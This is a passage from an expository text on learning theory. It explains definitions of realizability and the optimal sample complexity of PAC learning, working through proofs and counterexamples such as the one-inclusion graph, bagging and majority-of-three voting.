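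The prefix definition also lets an adversary make up labels as it goes, without choosing a target hypothesis beforehand. In the online game of Bousquet and colleagues, the adversary chooses an instance, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the label. Each new label only has to leave at least one hypothesis that fits all the examples so far. If the game never ends, some rule in cl(H) fits every example, so the labels are the same as if the adversary had followed that rule from the start. Against the integer thresholds, for example, an adversary can answer 1 forever, as if the target were the constant rule 1.

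Kalociński and Steifer note that Littlestone's original 1988 model fixed the target in advance, as many authors still do. Fixing the target makes no difference for a single mistake limit that holds for every realizable sequence. Lu gives a short proof for deterministic learners. Suppose an adversary with a changing target forces d + 1 mistakes by round T. Some hypothesis fits all the labels so far. If the adversary had fixed that hypothesis at the start and presented the same instances, the learner would have seen the same examples and made the same d + 1 mistakes.

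The difference appears when the number of mistakes only has to be finite and may depend on the target. Lu's example is the class of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 that output 1 when x ≥ c, where c is rational. Its VC dimension is 1. A learner can list the rational thresholds as c₁, c₂, … and always predict with the first one that fits the examples so far. If the target is fixed and its threshold is cₖ, the learner makes at most k − 1 mistakes, because each mistake rules out a threshold listed before cₖ.

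An adversary that can change the target can force a mistake in every round. It starts with the instance 1/2 and reveals whichever label the learner did not predict. Label 1 means that c is at most 1/2, and label 0 means that c is larger. The adversary then keeps presenting the midpoint of the remaining interval and contradicting the learner. The interval always contains a rational number, so every prefix is realizable. But if the learner is the one that goes through the list, no rational threshold fits the whole sequence, because that learner makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a rational threshold fits.

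## When is a distribution realizable, and which definition implies which?

When the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution P, no adversary picks the labels, and realizability becomes a property of P. Authors use at least four conditions. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. *The target is in the class.* Some rule c in H generates the labels, so that y = c(x) for every example.
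2. *P is strictly realizable.* Some h in H has er(h) = 0.
3. *P is realizable.* The infimum of er(h) over H is 0.
4. *The samples are realizable.* For every n, a sample of n independent examples from P is realizable with probability 1.

Each condition implies the next. The first two are almost the same. The last two are equivalent for classes with finite VC dimension, but not for all classes.

### The rule behind the labels

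*Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) uses the first condition. Its learner must succeed for every h in H when the labels are h(x), and the paper calls this setting realizable because a function in the class matches the adversary's choice exactly. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, also describe realizable learning as learning some h in H from examples (x, h(x)). Gonen, Hazan and Moran (2019), in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning*, start from a distribution over labelled examples and require a hypothesis with risk zero, as Sutherland does. Bousquet and colleagues and Hanneke and Moran use the infimum. Shay Moran co-wrote these last three papers, so the choice of definition does not divide researchers into rival schools. Work on hypotheses that are undefined on some instances uses the fourth condition as a definition.

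The first two conditions differ only on instances that never occur. Suppose x is always between 1 and 10, and the true rule outputs 1 on every integer. That rule is not an integer threshold, but h₁₀ has risk zero. We cannot distinguish the two conditions from examples, because if er(h) = 0, then y = h(x) with probability 1, so P is exactly the distribution that results from drawing x and labelling it with h.

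Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison use another variant, which requires some hypothesis to be correct on the whole support of P. If the examples are integers, the support is the set of examples with positive probability, and the condition is equivalent to some hypothesis having zero risk. On the real line, the support also contains limit points, and the condition is too strong if taken literally. Suppose x is uniform on [0, 1] and its label is 1 exactly when x ≤ 1/2. Both (1/2, 1) and (1/2, 0) are in the support, because examples with either label occur arbitrarily close to 1/2. No rule fits both, although the rule that generated the labels has zero risk.

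Diochnos requires H to contain every rule in C, the set of rules that might be the true one. This is equivalent to requiring that, for each c in C, a single hypothesis in H has zero risk under every distribution of x. If that hypothesis differed from c on some instance x₀, it would have risk 1 under the distribution that always draws x₀, so it must equal c everywhere.

A weaker requirement, which Diochnos also states, lets the hypothesis depend on the distribution as well as on c. On the interval [0, 1], this requirement can hold even when c is not in H. Let c output 1 everywhere, and let H consist of one rule for each a in the interval, which outputs 0 on a and 1 on everything else. A distribution can give positive probability to only countably many points, so some a has probability zero, and the rule for that a has zero risk. On the integers, the weaker requirement implies that c is in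 H if x may have any distribution, because some distributions give every integer positive probability, and under those a hypothesis with zero risk must equal c.

### An infimum that no hypothesis attains

Let every label be 1, and let x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …. The threshold h_z is wrong exactly when x > z, so

er(h_z) = 2^−(z+1) + 2^−(z+2) + … = 2^−z.

The risks are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their infimum is 0, but no threshold attains it. The distribution is therefore realizable but not strictly realizable.

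This cannot happen with a finite class, since a finite set of risks has a smallest member. It also cannot happen if some finite set of instances has probability 1, because there are only finitely many ways to label those instances.

Bousquet and colleagues write RE(H) for the set of realizable distributions and RE(h) for the set of distributions under which a particular h has zero risk. The distribution above belongs to RE(H) but to none of the sets RE(h_z). They use RE(h) to discuss *nonuniform learning*, a model that Benedek and Itai studied in 1994, in which the speed of learning may depend on h but must be the same for every distribution in RE(h). The model therefore does not cover distributions that belong to no RE(h).

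In the threshold example the missing rule is the constant 1, which is also the pointwise limit of the thresholds. To find the missing rule in general, one needs a distance that takes P into account:

dist(g, h) = P[g(x) ≠ h(x)].

This is the *L₁ distance* between two rules. The *L₁ closure* of H contains every rule that has members of H arbitrarily close to it. If only one of two rules mislabels an example, the two disagree on it, so

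|er(g) − er(h)| ≤ dist(g, h).

Moving from H to its L₁ closure therefore leaves the best-in-class risk L* unchanged.

If L* = 0, the L₁ closure always contains a rule with zero risk. To construct one, choose hypotheses h₁, h₂, … with er(hₖ) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ. If the probabilities of a sequence of events have a finite sum, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events occur (the *Borel–Cantelli lemma*). The risks er(hₖ) have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many of the hₖ mislabel a random example (x, y), and hₖ(x) = y for all large k. Let h*(x) be the value at which hₖ(x) settles, or 0 if it never does. Then h*(x) = y with probability 1, so h* has zero risk. It is in the closure because dist(hₖ, h*) = er(hₖ), which tends to 0.

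A realizable distribution therefore has no label noise, since x determines y except on a set of probability zero. The infimum definition is the strict definition applied to a larger class. Similarly, the prefix definition of a realizable sequence is the single-hypothesis definition applied to the pointwise closure of the class.

When L* is positive, the construction fails because hypotheses with nearly the same risk can be far apart. For this case, Hanneke and Moran assume that H is *totally bounded*, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a finite list of hypotheses in H such that every member of H is within ε of one on the list. They prove that the L₁ closure then contains a rule h* with er(h*) = L*, which extends Hanneke's 2012 result for classes with finite VC dimension.

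Their proof starts with a sequence of hypotheses whose risks tend to L*. Finitely many balls of radius 1/2 cover the class, so one of them contains infinitely many terms of the sequence. Some ball of radius 1/4 contains infinitely many of those terms, and so on. Picking a term from each ball in turn, each later in the sequence than the one before, gives a subsequence whose members get closer and closer together. The space of integrable functions is complete, so this subsequence has a limit h*, and the inequality above shows that h* has risk L*.

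Without the assumption of total boundedness, even the L₁ closure of a class may contain no rule that attains the infimum of the risk. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], let every label be 1, and let hₖ output the k-th binary digit of x, except that it outputs 0 whenever x < 2^−(k−1). The exception changes correct 1s to 0s on an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ, so er(hₖ) = 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, and the infimum is 1/2. For large k, the hypotheses disagree with one another about half the time, so no subsequence converges in L₁ and the closure has no rule with risk 1/2.

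Adding the pointwise limits to a class of rules on the integers leaves L* unchanged and guarantees that some rule attains it. This is because, under any distribution, some finite set of integers has almost all the probability, so a sequence of rules that converges at every integer also converges in L₁ distance. For a class on an interval, adding the pointwise limits can change L* completely.

### From the distribution to its samples

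Suppose L* = 0, and fix a sample size n. For any η > 0, some h in the class has er(h) ≤ η. The probability that h mislabels at least one of the n examples is at most nη, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). If h mislabels none of them, the sample is realizable. Hence

Pr[the sample is not realizable] ≤ nη for every η > 0,

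and the probability on the left must be 0.

The infinite sequence of examples is unrealizable only if one of its finite prefixes is. Each prefix is unrealizable with probability 0, and there are countably many prefixes, so with probability 1 every prefix is realizable, and therefore so is the whole sequence.

Bousquet and colleagues prove the same fact using a fixed list of hypotheses hₖ with er(hₖ) ≤ 2⁻ᵏ. The probability that hₖ mislabels one of the first t examples is at most t·2⁻ᵏ. These bounds have a finite sum over k, so by Borel–Cantelli, with probability 1, all but finitely many of the hₖ fit the first t examples. Using only countably many hypotheses avoids the question of whether "the sample is realizable" is an event with a well-defined probability. They need the result to run a learner designed for adversarial sequences on random data.

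The infimum definition guarantees only that the sequence is realizable under the prefix definition. In the threshold example, every positive integer eventually appears with probability 1, so no single threshold fits the whole sequence. Under strict realizability, the sequence also satisfies the single-hypothesis definition with probability 1, because some h has zero risk and that h fits the entire sequence.

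The argument also requires the error on each example to be either 0 or 1. A hypothesis that predicts real numbers can have a tiny average error and still be slightly wrong on every example.

### Realizable samples from an unrealizable distribution

The converse is false, because every sample can be realizable even when the distribution is not. Let x be uniform on [0, 1] and let every label be 1. Let H consist of the rules that output 1 on a finite subset of [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere. The rule for the set {x₁, …, xₙ} fits the sample with those points, so every sample is realizable. But x falls in any given finite set with probability zero, so every hypothesis has risk 1 and L* = 1.

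The constant rule 1 is a pointwise limit of this class, and adding it would lower L* from 1 to 0. On the integers, the same kind of class can have L* = 0 without the constant rule. If x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and every label is 1, the rule for the finite set {1, …, z} has risk 2^−z, which tends to 0 as z grows.

Requiring a single hypothesis to fit the whole infinite sequence does not guarantee that the hypothesis has low risk. If H contains a rule for each countable subset of [0, 1], the rule for {x₁, x₂, …} fits every example, but its risk is still 1.

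*The universal Glivenko-Cantelli property* (van Handel, 2010) also uses the finite-subset class as a counterexample. The class is totally bounded under every distribution, and under the uniform distribution all its members are at distance zero from one another. Yet a finite set can contain the entire sample while having probability zero, so observed frequencies do not converge to probabilities uniformly over the class. Total boundedness therefore guarantees that a best rule exists in the L₁ closure, but not that its risk can be estimated from samples.

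These classes are uncountable, but a countable class can fail in the same way. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and for k = 1, 2, 3, … let hₖ output the k-th binary digit of x. The digits are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. If every label is 1, each hₖ fits a sample of n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, independently of the others. Since there are infinitely many hₖ, some hₖ fits the sample with probability 1, even though every hₖ has risk 1/2.

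If the labels are also fair coin tosses, each hₖ still matches all n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The sample is therefore still realizable with probability 1, even though no rule can predict a new label better than chance.

### When realizable samples are enough

For a class with finite VC dimension, the converse holds. Suppose samples of every size are realizable with probability 1. Fix ε > 0, and take n large enough for uniform convergence with accuracy ε and δ = 1/2. Then, with probability at least 1/2, every hypothesis has risk within ε of its empirical risk. With probability 1, some hypothesis has empirical risk zero. Both are therefore true for at least one sample, and the hypothesis with zero empirical risk on that sample has risk at most ε. So L* ≤ ε, and since ε was arbitrary, L* = 0.

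The proof works for any δ below 1, so it only requires the probability of a realizable sample to stay above some positive number as n grows. Therefore, for a class with finite VC dimension, either L* = 0 and every sample is realizable with probability 1, or L* > 0 and the probability of a realizable sample tends to zero.

Finite VC dimension is more than the argument requires. It provides a single sample size that works for every distribution, whereas here P is fixed. A class has the *universal Glivenko–Cantelli property* if, for every distribution of x,

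E[ sup over h in H of | (number of i ≤ n with h(xᵢ) = 1)/n − P[h(x) = 1] | ] → 0 as n → ∞.

The convergence may be arbitrarily slow, and its speed may depend on the distribution. The name refers to Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli, who proved this kind of convergence in 1933 for the sets x ≤ a on the real line.

The definition is about the hypotheses' outputs, but applying it separately to the examples with label 1 and those with label 0 gives the same convergence for errors. Suppose every sample is realizable with probability 1. Then some hypothesis has empirical risk zero and risk at least L*, so the largest gap between risk and empirical risk is at least L*. The expected value of this largest gap tends to zero as the sample size grows, so L* = 0.

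Bousquet and colleagues compare this universal property with its uniform version, in which one rate of convergence must hold for all distributions. The uniform version is equivalent to finite VC dimension. The universal version is equivalent to ERM always succeeding eventually, whichever minimizer it returns, with no guarantee of how soon.

Their example of the difference is the class of all rules on the positive integers. Its VC dimension is infinite, but it has the universal property because, for any distribution, some finite set of integers has almost all the probability, and the frequencies of those integers all converge. Every other class of rules on the integers is a subset of this one, so it has the property too. So on the integers, or on any countable set of instances, realizable samples always come from a realizable distribution. Any counterexample needs an uncountable instance space,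 like the interval in the examples above.

Hanneke and Moran note that a class has the universal property whenever it lacks a certain kind of infinite tree, which also governs learning curves. They also show that the property implies total boundedness. If the hypotheses have the property, so do the sets on which pairs of them disagree. For any ε, some list of m instances therefore estimates all the distances dist(g, h) to within ε at once, so two hypotheses that label those instances identically are within ε of each other. There are at most 2ᵐ labellings, so choosing one hypothesis for each labelling that occurs gives a finite set with a member within ε of every hypothesis in the class. Every class with the universal property therefore has a rule in its L₁ closure that attains L*.

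Van Handel's main theorem describes exactly which classes have the property, under two technical conditions. The instance space must be a standard space, such as the real line, and the class must be *separable*, meaning that it has a countable subclass whose members can match any hypothesis in the class on any finite set of instances. The finite-subset class on [0, 1] is not separable, because countably many finite sets miss most points of the interval.

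For a separable class, the universal property is equivalent to total boundedness under every distribution, and also to the absence of a *Boolean σ-independent sequence*. This is a sequence h₁, h₂, … in H such that every infinite string of 0s and 1s equals h₁(x), h₂(x), … for some instance x. The binary-digit class contains one, namely the digits in even positions, because these can form any string when the digits in odd positions are all 0.

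By this theorem, a separable class without the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property contains such a sequence, and some distribution of x makes the outputs h₁(x), h₂(x), … independent fair coin tosses. If the labels are also fair coin tosses, independent of x, then, as with the binary digits, every sample is realizable with probability 1, but every rule has risk 1/2. So for separable classes, realizable samples imply L* = 0 under every distribution if and only if the class has the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property.

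### When the class is as good as any rule

Noise makes L* positive, but L* may still equal the *Bayes risk*, the smallest risk that any rule can have. A rule attains the Bayes risk by outputting the more likely label for each x. If p(x) is the probability of label 1 given x, the Bayes risk is the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)).

Hanneke and Moran call a distribution *Bayes-realizable* when L* equals the Bayes risk, so that no rule at all has lower risk than the class can approach. Every realizable distribution is Bayes-realizable, since no risk is below zero. In the other direction, a Bayes-realizable distribution is realizable only if its Bayes risk is zero. For the integer thresholds, the possibilities look like this:

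| Distribution | Bayes risk | L* | Realizable? | Bayes-realizable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, every label 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| x uniform on 1 to 10, labels from h₄, each flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| x uniform on 1 to 10, label 1 exactly when x is even | 0 | 0.5 | No | No |

The second row is an example of *random classification noise*, which flips each label with the same probability η < 1/2. Suppose the true rule is c, and h disagrees with c on a fraction r of instances. Then h is wrong about the noisy label if it agrees with c and the noise flips the label, or if it disagrees with c and the noise leaves the label alone:

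er(h) = (1 − r)η + r(1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η)r.

This increases with r, so the noise raises the risks without changing their order. If c belongs to H, then L* = η and the distribution is Bayes-realizable.

Diochnos uses this fact to explain why ERM can still work with noisy labels. For most of the chapter, the realizability assumption applies to the data before the noise process acts on it. "Realizable" can therefore describe a learning problem in which no hypothesis fits the learner's actual sample. Diochnos uses "risk" only for the error rate against the true labels and calls the error rate against the noisy labels the "disagreement rate".

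A noisy distribution can also have an infimum that no hypothesis attains. Let x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and let each label be 1 with probability 1 − β, where β < 1/2. Then

er(h_z) = β + (1 − 2β)·2^−z.

The infimum and the Bayes risk are both β, so the distribution is Bayes-realizable. Only the rule that always predicts 1 attains this risk. Hanneke and Moran construct a distribution of this type for every infinite class, as part of a proof that there is a limit to how fast one can learn from noisy data.

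They regard distributions that are not Bayes-realizable as easier for an agnostic learner, because some learners approach the Bayes risk under every distribution without using H. When L* is above the Bayes risk, the risk of such a learner eventually falls below L*, making its excess risk negative.

### What a sample can reveal about L*

For a class with finite VC dimension, a learner can estimate L* by the smallest empirical risk in the class. If every hypothesis's empirical risk is within ε of its true risk, this estimate is within ε of L*. The number of examples needed to ensure this with probability at least 1 − δ depends on the VC dimension, ε and δ, but not on P. Computing the estimate can be slow, because it requires solving the minimum-disagreement problem, which is NP-hard for halfspaces.

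If the VC dimension is infinite, no method can estimate L* for every distribution from a fixed number of examples. Take N instances that the class shatters, and draw x uniformly from them. Suppose first that a fair coin toss fixes each instance's label in advance. Then L* = 0, because the class can produce any labelling of the N instances. Now suppose instead that a new coin toss decides the label every time an instance appears. Then L* = 1/2. The two kinds of data look different only if some instance appears twice, and with n examples the probability of that is at most n²/(2N). Since the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, N can be chosen large enough to make a repeat very unlikely for any given n.

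The same argument applies to the Bayes risk, which is the best-in-class risk for the class of all rules. If there are infinitely many possible instances, no fixed sample size is enough to estimate the Bayes risk for every distribution. A learner with a threshold class can estimate how well the best threshold does, but no fixed number of examples is always enough to estimate how much of that threshold's error is noise.

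If a sample is not realizable, then L* > 0, except on an event of probability zero. But no finite sample can prove that L* = 0, even for a class with a single hypothesis.

A realizable sample can support at most an upper bound on L*. We can alter any realizable distribution P slightly by replacing each example, with probability ρ, with a fixed instance x₀ whose label is a fair coin toss. Every rule is wrong on half of these replacements on average, so the altered distribution has L* of at least ρ/2. A sample of n examples contains no replacements with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nρ. If n is 1,000 and ρ is one in a million, at least 99.9% of samples are unchanged. Any test that accepts P as realizable with probability p must accept the altered distribution with probability at least p − nρ, and ρ can be arbitrarily small.

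If the class has the universal Glivenko–Cantelli property, a simple procedure with an endless supply of examples will eventually decide correctly whether P is realizable. It calls P realizable for as long as the sample is realizable. If L* = 0, the verdict never changes. If L* > 0, the probability that the sample is still realizable tends to zero, so with probability 1 the sample stops being realizable after finitely many examples, and the verdict is correct from then on. Until the verdict changes, nobody running the procedure can tell whether it will. For the finite-subset class on [0, 1], which lacks the property, the verdict would stay "realizable" forever even though L* = 1.

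Finite samples cannot distinguish strict realizability from the infimum version either. If x = k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and every label is 1, no threshold has zero risk. Replacing every x above 40 with 40 gives the threshold h₄₀ zero risk, but a sample of a million examples has less than one chance in a million of containing an instance that the change affects.

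## How many examples are enough when the distribution is realizable?

No finite sample can confirm that L* = 0. If a learner can assume it, the best possible sample complexity is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Up to a constant factor, the number of examples needed therefore depends on the class only through d.

### Finite classes

Suppose H is finite and L* = 0. The sample is then realizable with probability 1, so ERM returns a hypothesis that fits it perfectly. The risk of that hypothesis can exceed ε only if some hypothesis with risk above ε fits all n examples.

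1. Fix a hypothesis with risk above ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it fits all n of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ.
3. There are at most |H| such hypotheses. By the union bound, at least one of them fits the sample with probability at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ.
4. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εn), which is at most δ whenever

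n ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε.

For 1,000 hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 100 × ln(20,000) ≈ 990.3, so 991 examples are enough. The size of the class has little effect because it appears inside a logarithm. For a million hypotheses, 1,682 examples are enough. Halving ε doubles the right-hand side.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had matching upper and lower bounds for finite classes by 1964, according to *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023).

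### Infinite classes

A direct argument works for the integer thresholds, where the finite-class bound is useless. Let the learner output the threshold at the largest instance with label 1, or h₀ if there is none. If the true threshold is z, this learner errs only on integers between its threshold and z. Let a be the largest integer for which the integers from a to z have total probability above ε. (If there is no such a, the risk is at most ε.) Once the sample contains an integer from a to z, the risk is at most ε. The sample contains none of these integers with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 299 examples are enough for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. A learner that returns an arbitrary threshold that fits the sample could also err on the other side of z, which doubles the bound on the failure probability and raises the number to 368.

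For a general class of VC dimension d, the standard proof uses a second sample S′ of n examples, often called a *ghost sample*, that the learner never sees.

1. Suppose some h fits the real sample S but has risk above ε. On average it makes more than εn errors on S′, and if n ≥ 8/ε, it makes at least εn/2 errors with probability at least 1/2. So the probability that such an h exists is at most twice the probability that some h makes no errors on S and at least εn/2 on S′.
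2. Pair the i-th example of S with the i-th example of S′, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to swap them. The swaps do not change any probabilities. If a fixed h makes k errors on the 2n examples, all k have to land in S′, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k ≥ εn/2 that is at most 2^(−εn/2).
3. Hypotheses that label the 2n instances identically make the same errors, so the union bound needs only one term for each labelling. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (2en/d)ᵈ labellings.

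The probability that ERM can go wrong is therefore at most 2(2en/d)ᵈ · 2^(−εn/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, takes from Blumer and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits the sample satisfies

er(h) ≤ (2/n) · (d log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

The right-hand side is at most ε when the number of examples is of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. For thresholds with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives about 3,940 examples, more than ten times the 368 from the direct argument.

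The proof also assumes that its events have well-defined probabilities. This assumption always holds when the instances are integers, but it can fail in general. *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* (2026) constructs a class of nested sets with VC dimension 1 and a learner that always fits the sample but does not meet the realizable goal.

### Why proper learners sometimes need the extra logarithm

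The factor log(1/ε) is sometimes necessary. Suppose the domain is the integers from 1 to 101, and the class contains one rule for each integer i, which outputs 1 on i and 0 on the rest. This class has VC dimension 1. Suppose also that one of these rules is the target, and that x is drawn uniformly from the 100 integers on which the target outputs 0. The learner then sees only the label 0. Every other rule in the class has risk 1/100, so if ε is below 0.01, a proper learner has to output the target itself. To do that, it has to identify the one integer that never occurs.

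If any of the other 100 integers is missing from the sample, the learner must guess between at least two candidates. Seeing all 100 takes about 519 draws on average, because most of the later draws repeat earlier ones. This is the coupon collector problem, and for N integers the average is about N ln N. An improper learner can output the constant 0, which has zero risk here, without seeing any examples.

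*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to construct a class of VC dimension d for every d. On each of these classes, every proper learner needs at least a constant times (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples.

They also identify which classes cause the problem. The *hollow star number* of a class is the size of the largest finite sample that is unrealizable but becomes realizable when any one example is removed. In the class above it is 101, because labelling every integer 0 is unrealizable, but any 100 of those examples fit some rule. For thresholds it is 2, since every unrealizable sample contains two examples that no single threshold fits. For halfspaces in k dimensions it is k + 2.

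If the hollow star number is infinite, the number of examples proper learners need includes the factor log(1/ε) for arbitrarily small values of ε. If it is finite and the class contains its pointwise limits, some proper learner avoids the factor, but the constant in its bound depends on the hollow star number.

That learner may have to choose carefully among the hypotheses that fit. For halfspaces in two or more dimensions, some ERM learners need the factor, but the *support vector machine* (SVM) does not. An SVM picks the halfspace with the widest gap between the two labels. Its choice depends on at most k + 1 of the examples, and deleting any of the others leaves it unchanged. Bousquet and colleagues used this stability to prove that an SVM needs only on the order of (k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, which settled a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis raised in 1974.

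### How many examples every learner needs

Improper learners also need a minimum number of examples. The part of this lower bound that depends on d uses d instances that the class shatters, with d ≥ 2 and ε ≤ 1/8. One instance has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Fair coin tosses determine the labels of these rare instances. Because the class shatters the instances, the distribution is realizable however the coins land.

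Suppose the learner sees n = (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average only 8εn = (d − 1)/4 of them are rare instances, so on average at least three quarters of the rare instances are missing from the sample. The learner has no information about their labels and gets each one wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected risk is therefore at least

1/2 × 3/4 × 8ε = 3ε.

Errors on the rare instances contribute at most 8ε. For the average contribution to reach 3ε, the contribution must exceed ε with probability at least 2/7. So for some choice of labels the learner fails with probability at least 2/7, and any learner with δ < 2/7 needs more than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a bound with this constant in 1989.

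The part that depends on δ needs only two hypotheses that agree on one instance and disagree on another. Give the second instance a probability slightly above ε. It is missing from the sample with probability close to (1 − ε)ⁿ. A deterministic learner then produces the same output whichever hypothesis is the target, so for one of the two its risk is above ε. Hence (1 − ε)ⁿ can be at most δ, which requires

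n ≥ ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ).

Every class with at least three hypotheses contains such a pair. For integer thresholds, this lower bound equals the direct upper bound. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 299 examples are enough, and no deterministic learner can succeed with 298.

Together, the two parts give a lower bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. The ERM bound is larger by a factor of up to log(1/ε), and for decades nobody knew whether an improper learner could avoid this extra factor for every class.

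### The one-inclusion graph

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth removed the logarithm from the bound on the *expected* risk in the late 1980s. Their learner takes the n instances in the sample, together with the new instance x it must label, and builds the *one-inclusion graph*. The vertices of this graph are the labellings that the class produces on these n + 1 instances, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one instance.

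The learner knows every label except that of x, so at most two vertices fit. If only one fits, the learner predicts its label for x. If two fit, they differ only on x, so an edge joins them. The learner gives every edge a direction before seeing any labels, and it predicts the label for x at the vertex this edge points to.

Suppose the true labelling is the vertex v, and we hide each of the n + 1 labels in turn. The prediction is wrong exactly when the edge for the hidden label points away from v, so the number of wrong predictions is the number of edges that point away from v, called its *out-degree*. Since the examples are i.i.d., each of the n + 1 instances is equally likely to be the new one. So if no vertex has out-degree above d, the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1).

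Such directions exist because every set U of vertices has at most d|U| edges among its members. The proof is an induction on the number of instances. Delete one instance x from the labellings in U, let U′ be the set of labellings that result, and let A be the set of those that occurred with both labels on x. Then |U| = |U′| + |A|. U has |A| edges between labellings that differ on x, and its other edges number at most the edges in U′ plus the edges in A. If A shatters a set, U shatters that set with x added, so A has VC dimension at most d − 1. By induction, the number of edges in U is at most

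d|U′| + (d − 1)|A| + |A| = d|U|.

A form of Hall's theorem then lets us assign each edge to one of its two ends so that no vertex receives more than d edges. Each edge points away from the vertex that receives it. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) extends this argument to agnostic data.

The labellings of n + 1 distinct integers by thresholds form a path from all 0s to all 1s. If every edge points towards the labelling with fewer 1s, each vertex has out-degree at most 1. The learner then predicts 0 whenever both labels fit the examples, so its predictions match the threshold at the largest instance with label 1.

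A small expected risk does not guarantee a small risk with high probability. Markov's inequality only bounds the risk by d/((n + 1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ, and this bound grows like 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion rule always does much better. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) refuted this in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* by choosing bad directions for the graph's edges.

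In the simplest example, the instances are the integers from 1 to 2n, and the class contains the constant 0 and the rules that output 1 on a single integer. The target is the constant 0, and x is drawn uniformly. For each set of n + 1 integers, one edge may point away from the all-0 labelling while keeping the out-degree at most 1. Each such edge causes one wrong prediction, and the edges are chosen so that these errors are concentrated on a few training sets.

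The construction uses all the n-element training sets whose sums leave the same remainder when divided by 2n + 1. Removing different integers from a set of n + 1 leaves sums with different remainders, so each set of n + 1 contains at most one of the chosen training sets. The directions can therefore make the learner wrong on every unseen integer when it is given a chosen training set. For the remainder shared by the most training sets, the chosen sets make up at least a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of the total, and the risk on them is 1/2. A refined version applies to most classes of practical interest, including halfspaces in two or more dimensions when the instances come from a suitable countable set. In this version, for a range of values of δ, the risk is at least a constant times d/(nδ) with probability at least δ.

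### Removing the logarithm by voting

The learners that finally reached the lower bound all combine hypotheses by voting. The idea behind them, from Hans Simon's 2015 work, is that two hypotheses trained on different data rarely make the same mistake.

Suppose h has risk p, and g fits m examples that are independent of h. About pm of these examples fall where h is wrong, and g labels all of them correctly. By the ERM bound, g's error rate within that region is at most about (d/(pm)) log(pm/d), leaving out the term for δ. Multiplying by p, the probability that both are wrong on a new example is at most about

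(d/m) · log(pm/d).

If p is already of order d/m, the logarithm is a constant. Simon applied this step repeatedly to independent samples, which left an extra factor that grows very slowly.

Hanneke removed the extra factor by letting the training sets overlap. The algorithm splits the sample into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and calls itself three times on S₀. Each call adds a different pair of the remaining quarters to all of its training sets. The recursion stops when the part left to split has at most three examples. The algorithm then runs ERM on every training set and takes a majority vote of the resulting hypotheses.

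The hypotheses from each call are independent of the quarter that call left out, and the hypotheses from the other two calls all fit that quarter, so Simon's argument applies between calls. If the overall vote is wrong on some x, then the vote within at least one call is wrong on x, and so are at least a quarter of the hypotheses from the other two calls. These shared mistakes are rare enough that induction gives a risk of at most 1,800(d + ln(18/δ))/(n + 1) with probability at least 1 − δ.

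Hanneke's algorithm produces 2,187 training sets from 16,384 examples. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, showed that the older method of *bagging* needs far fewer. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, builds training sets by drawing examples at random from the sample, with replacement, then runs ERM on each set and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2n/δ) training sets, which is 242 for 16,384 examples and δ = 0.05, each between 2% and 100% of the sample's size. The risk is then at most a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/n, but Larsen does not specify the constant.

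In 2023, Aden-Ali and colleagues repaired the one-inclusion rule by training it on many prefixes of the sample, from the first n/4 examples up to the first n − 1, and taking a majority vote of the resulting rules. The rule trained on t examples has expected risk of about d/t. These risks add up to about d ln 4 when t starts at n/4, compared with about d ln n when it starts at 1, so the average over these prefixes is of order d/n. Each rule can also be tested on the next example, which it wasn't trained on, and Aden-Ali and colleagues use this to show that the average risk is small with high probability. The vote is wrong only when at least half of the rules are wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average risk. The final bound is 9.64(d + ln(2/δ))/n.

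The simplest method, which came last, splits the sample into three equal blocks, uses any fixed deterministic rule to choose a hypothesis that fits each block, and takes the majority vote. An earlier paper showed that this method has the best possible expected risk, up to a constant, and conjectured the high-probability result that *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) proved.

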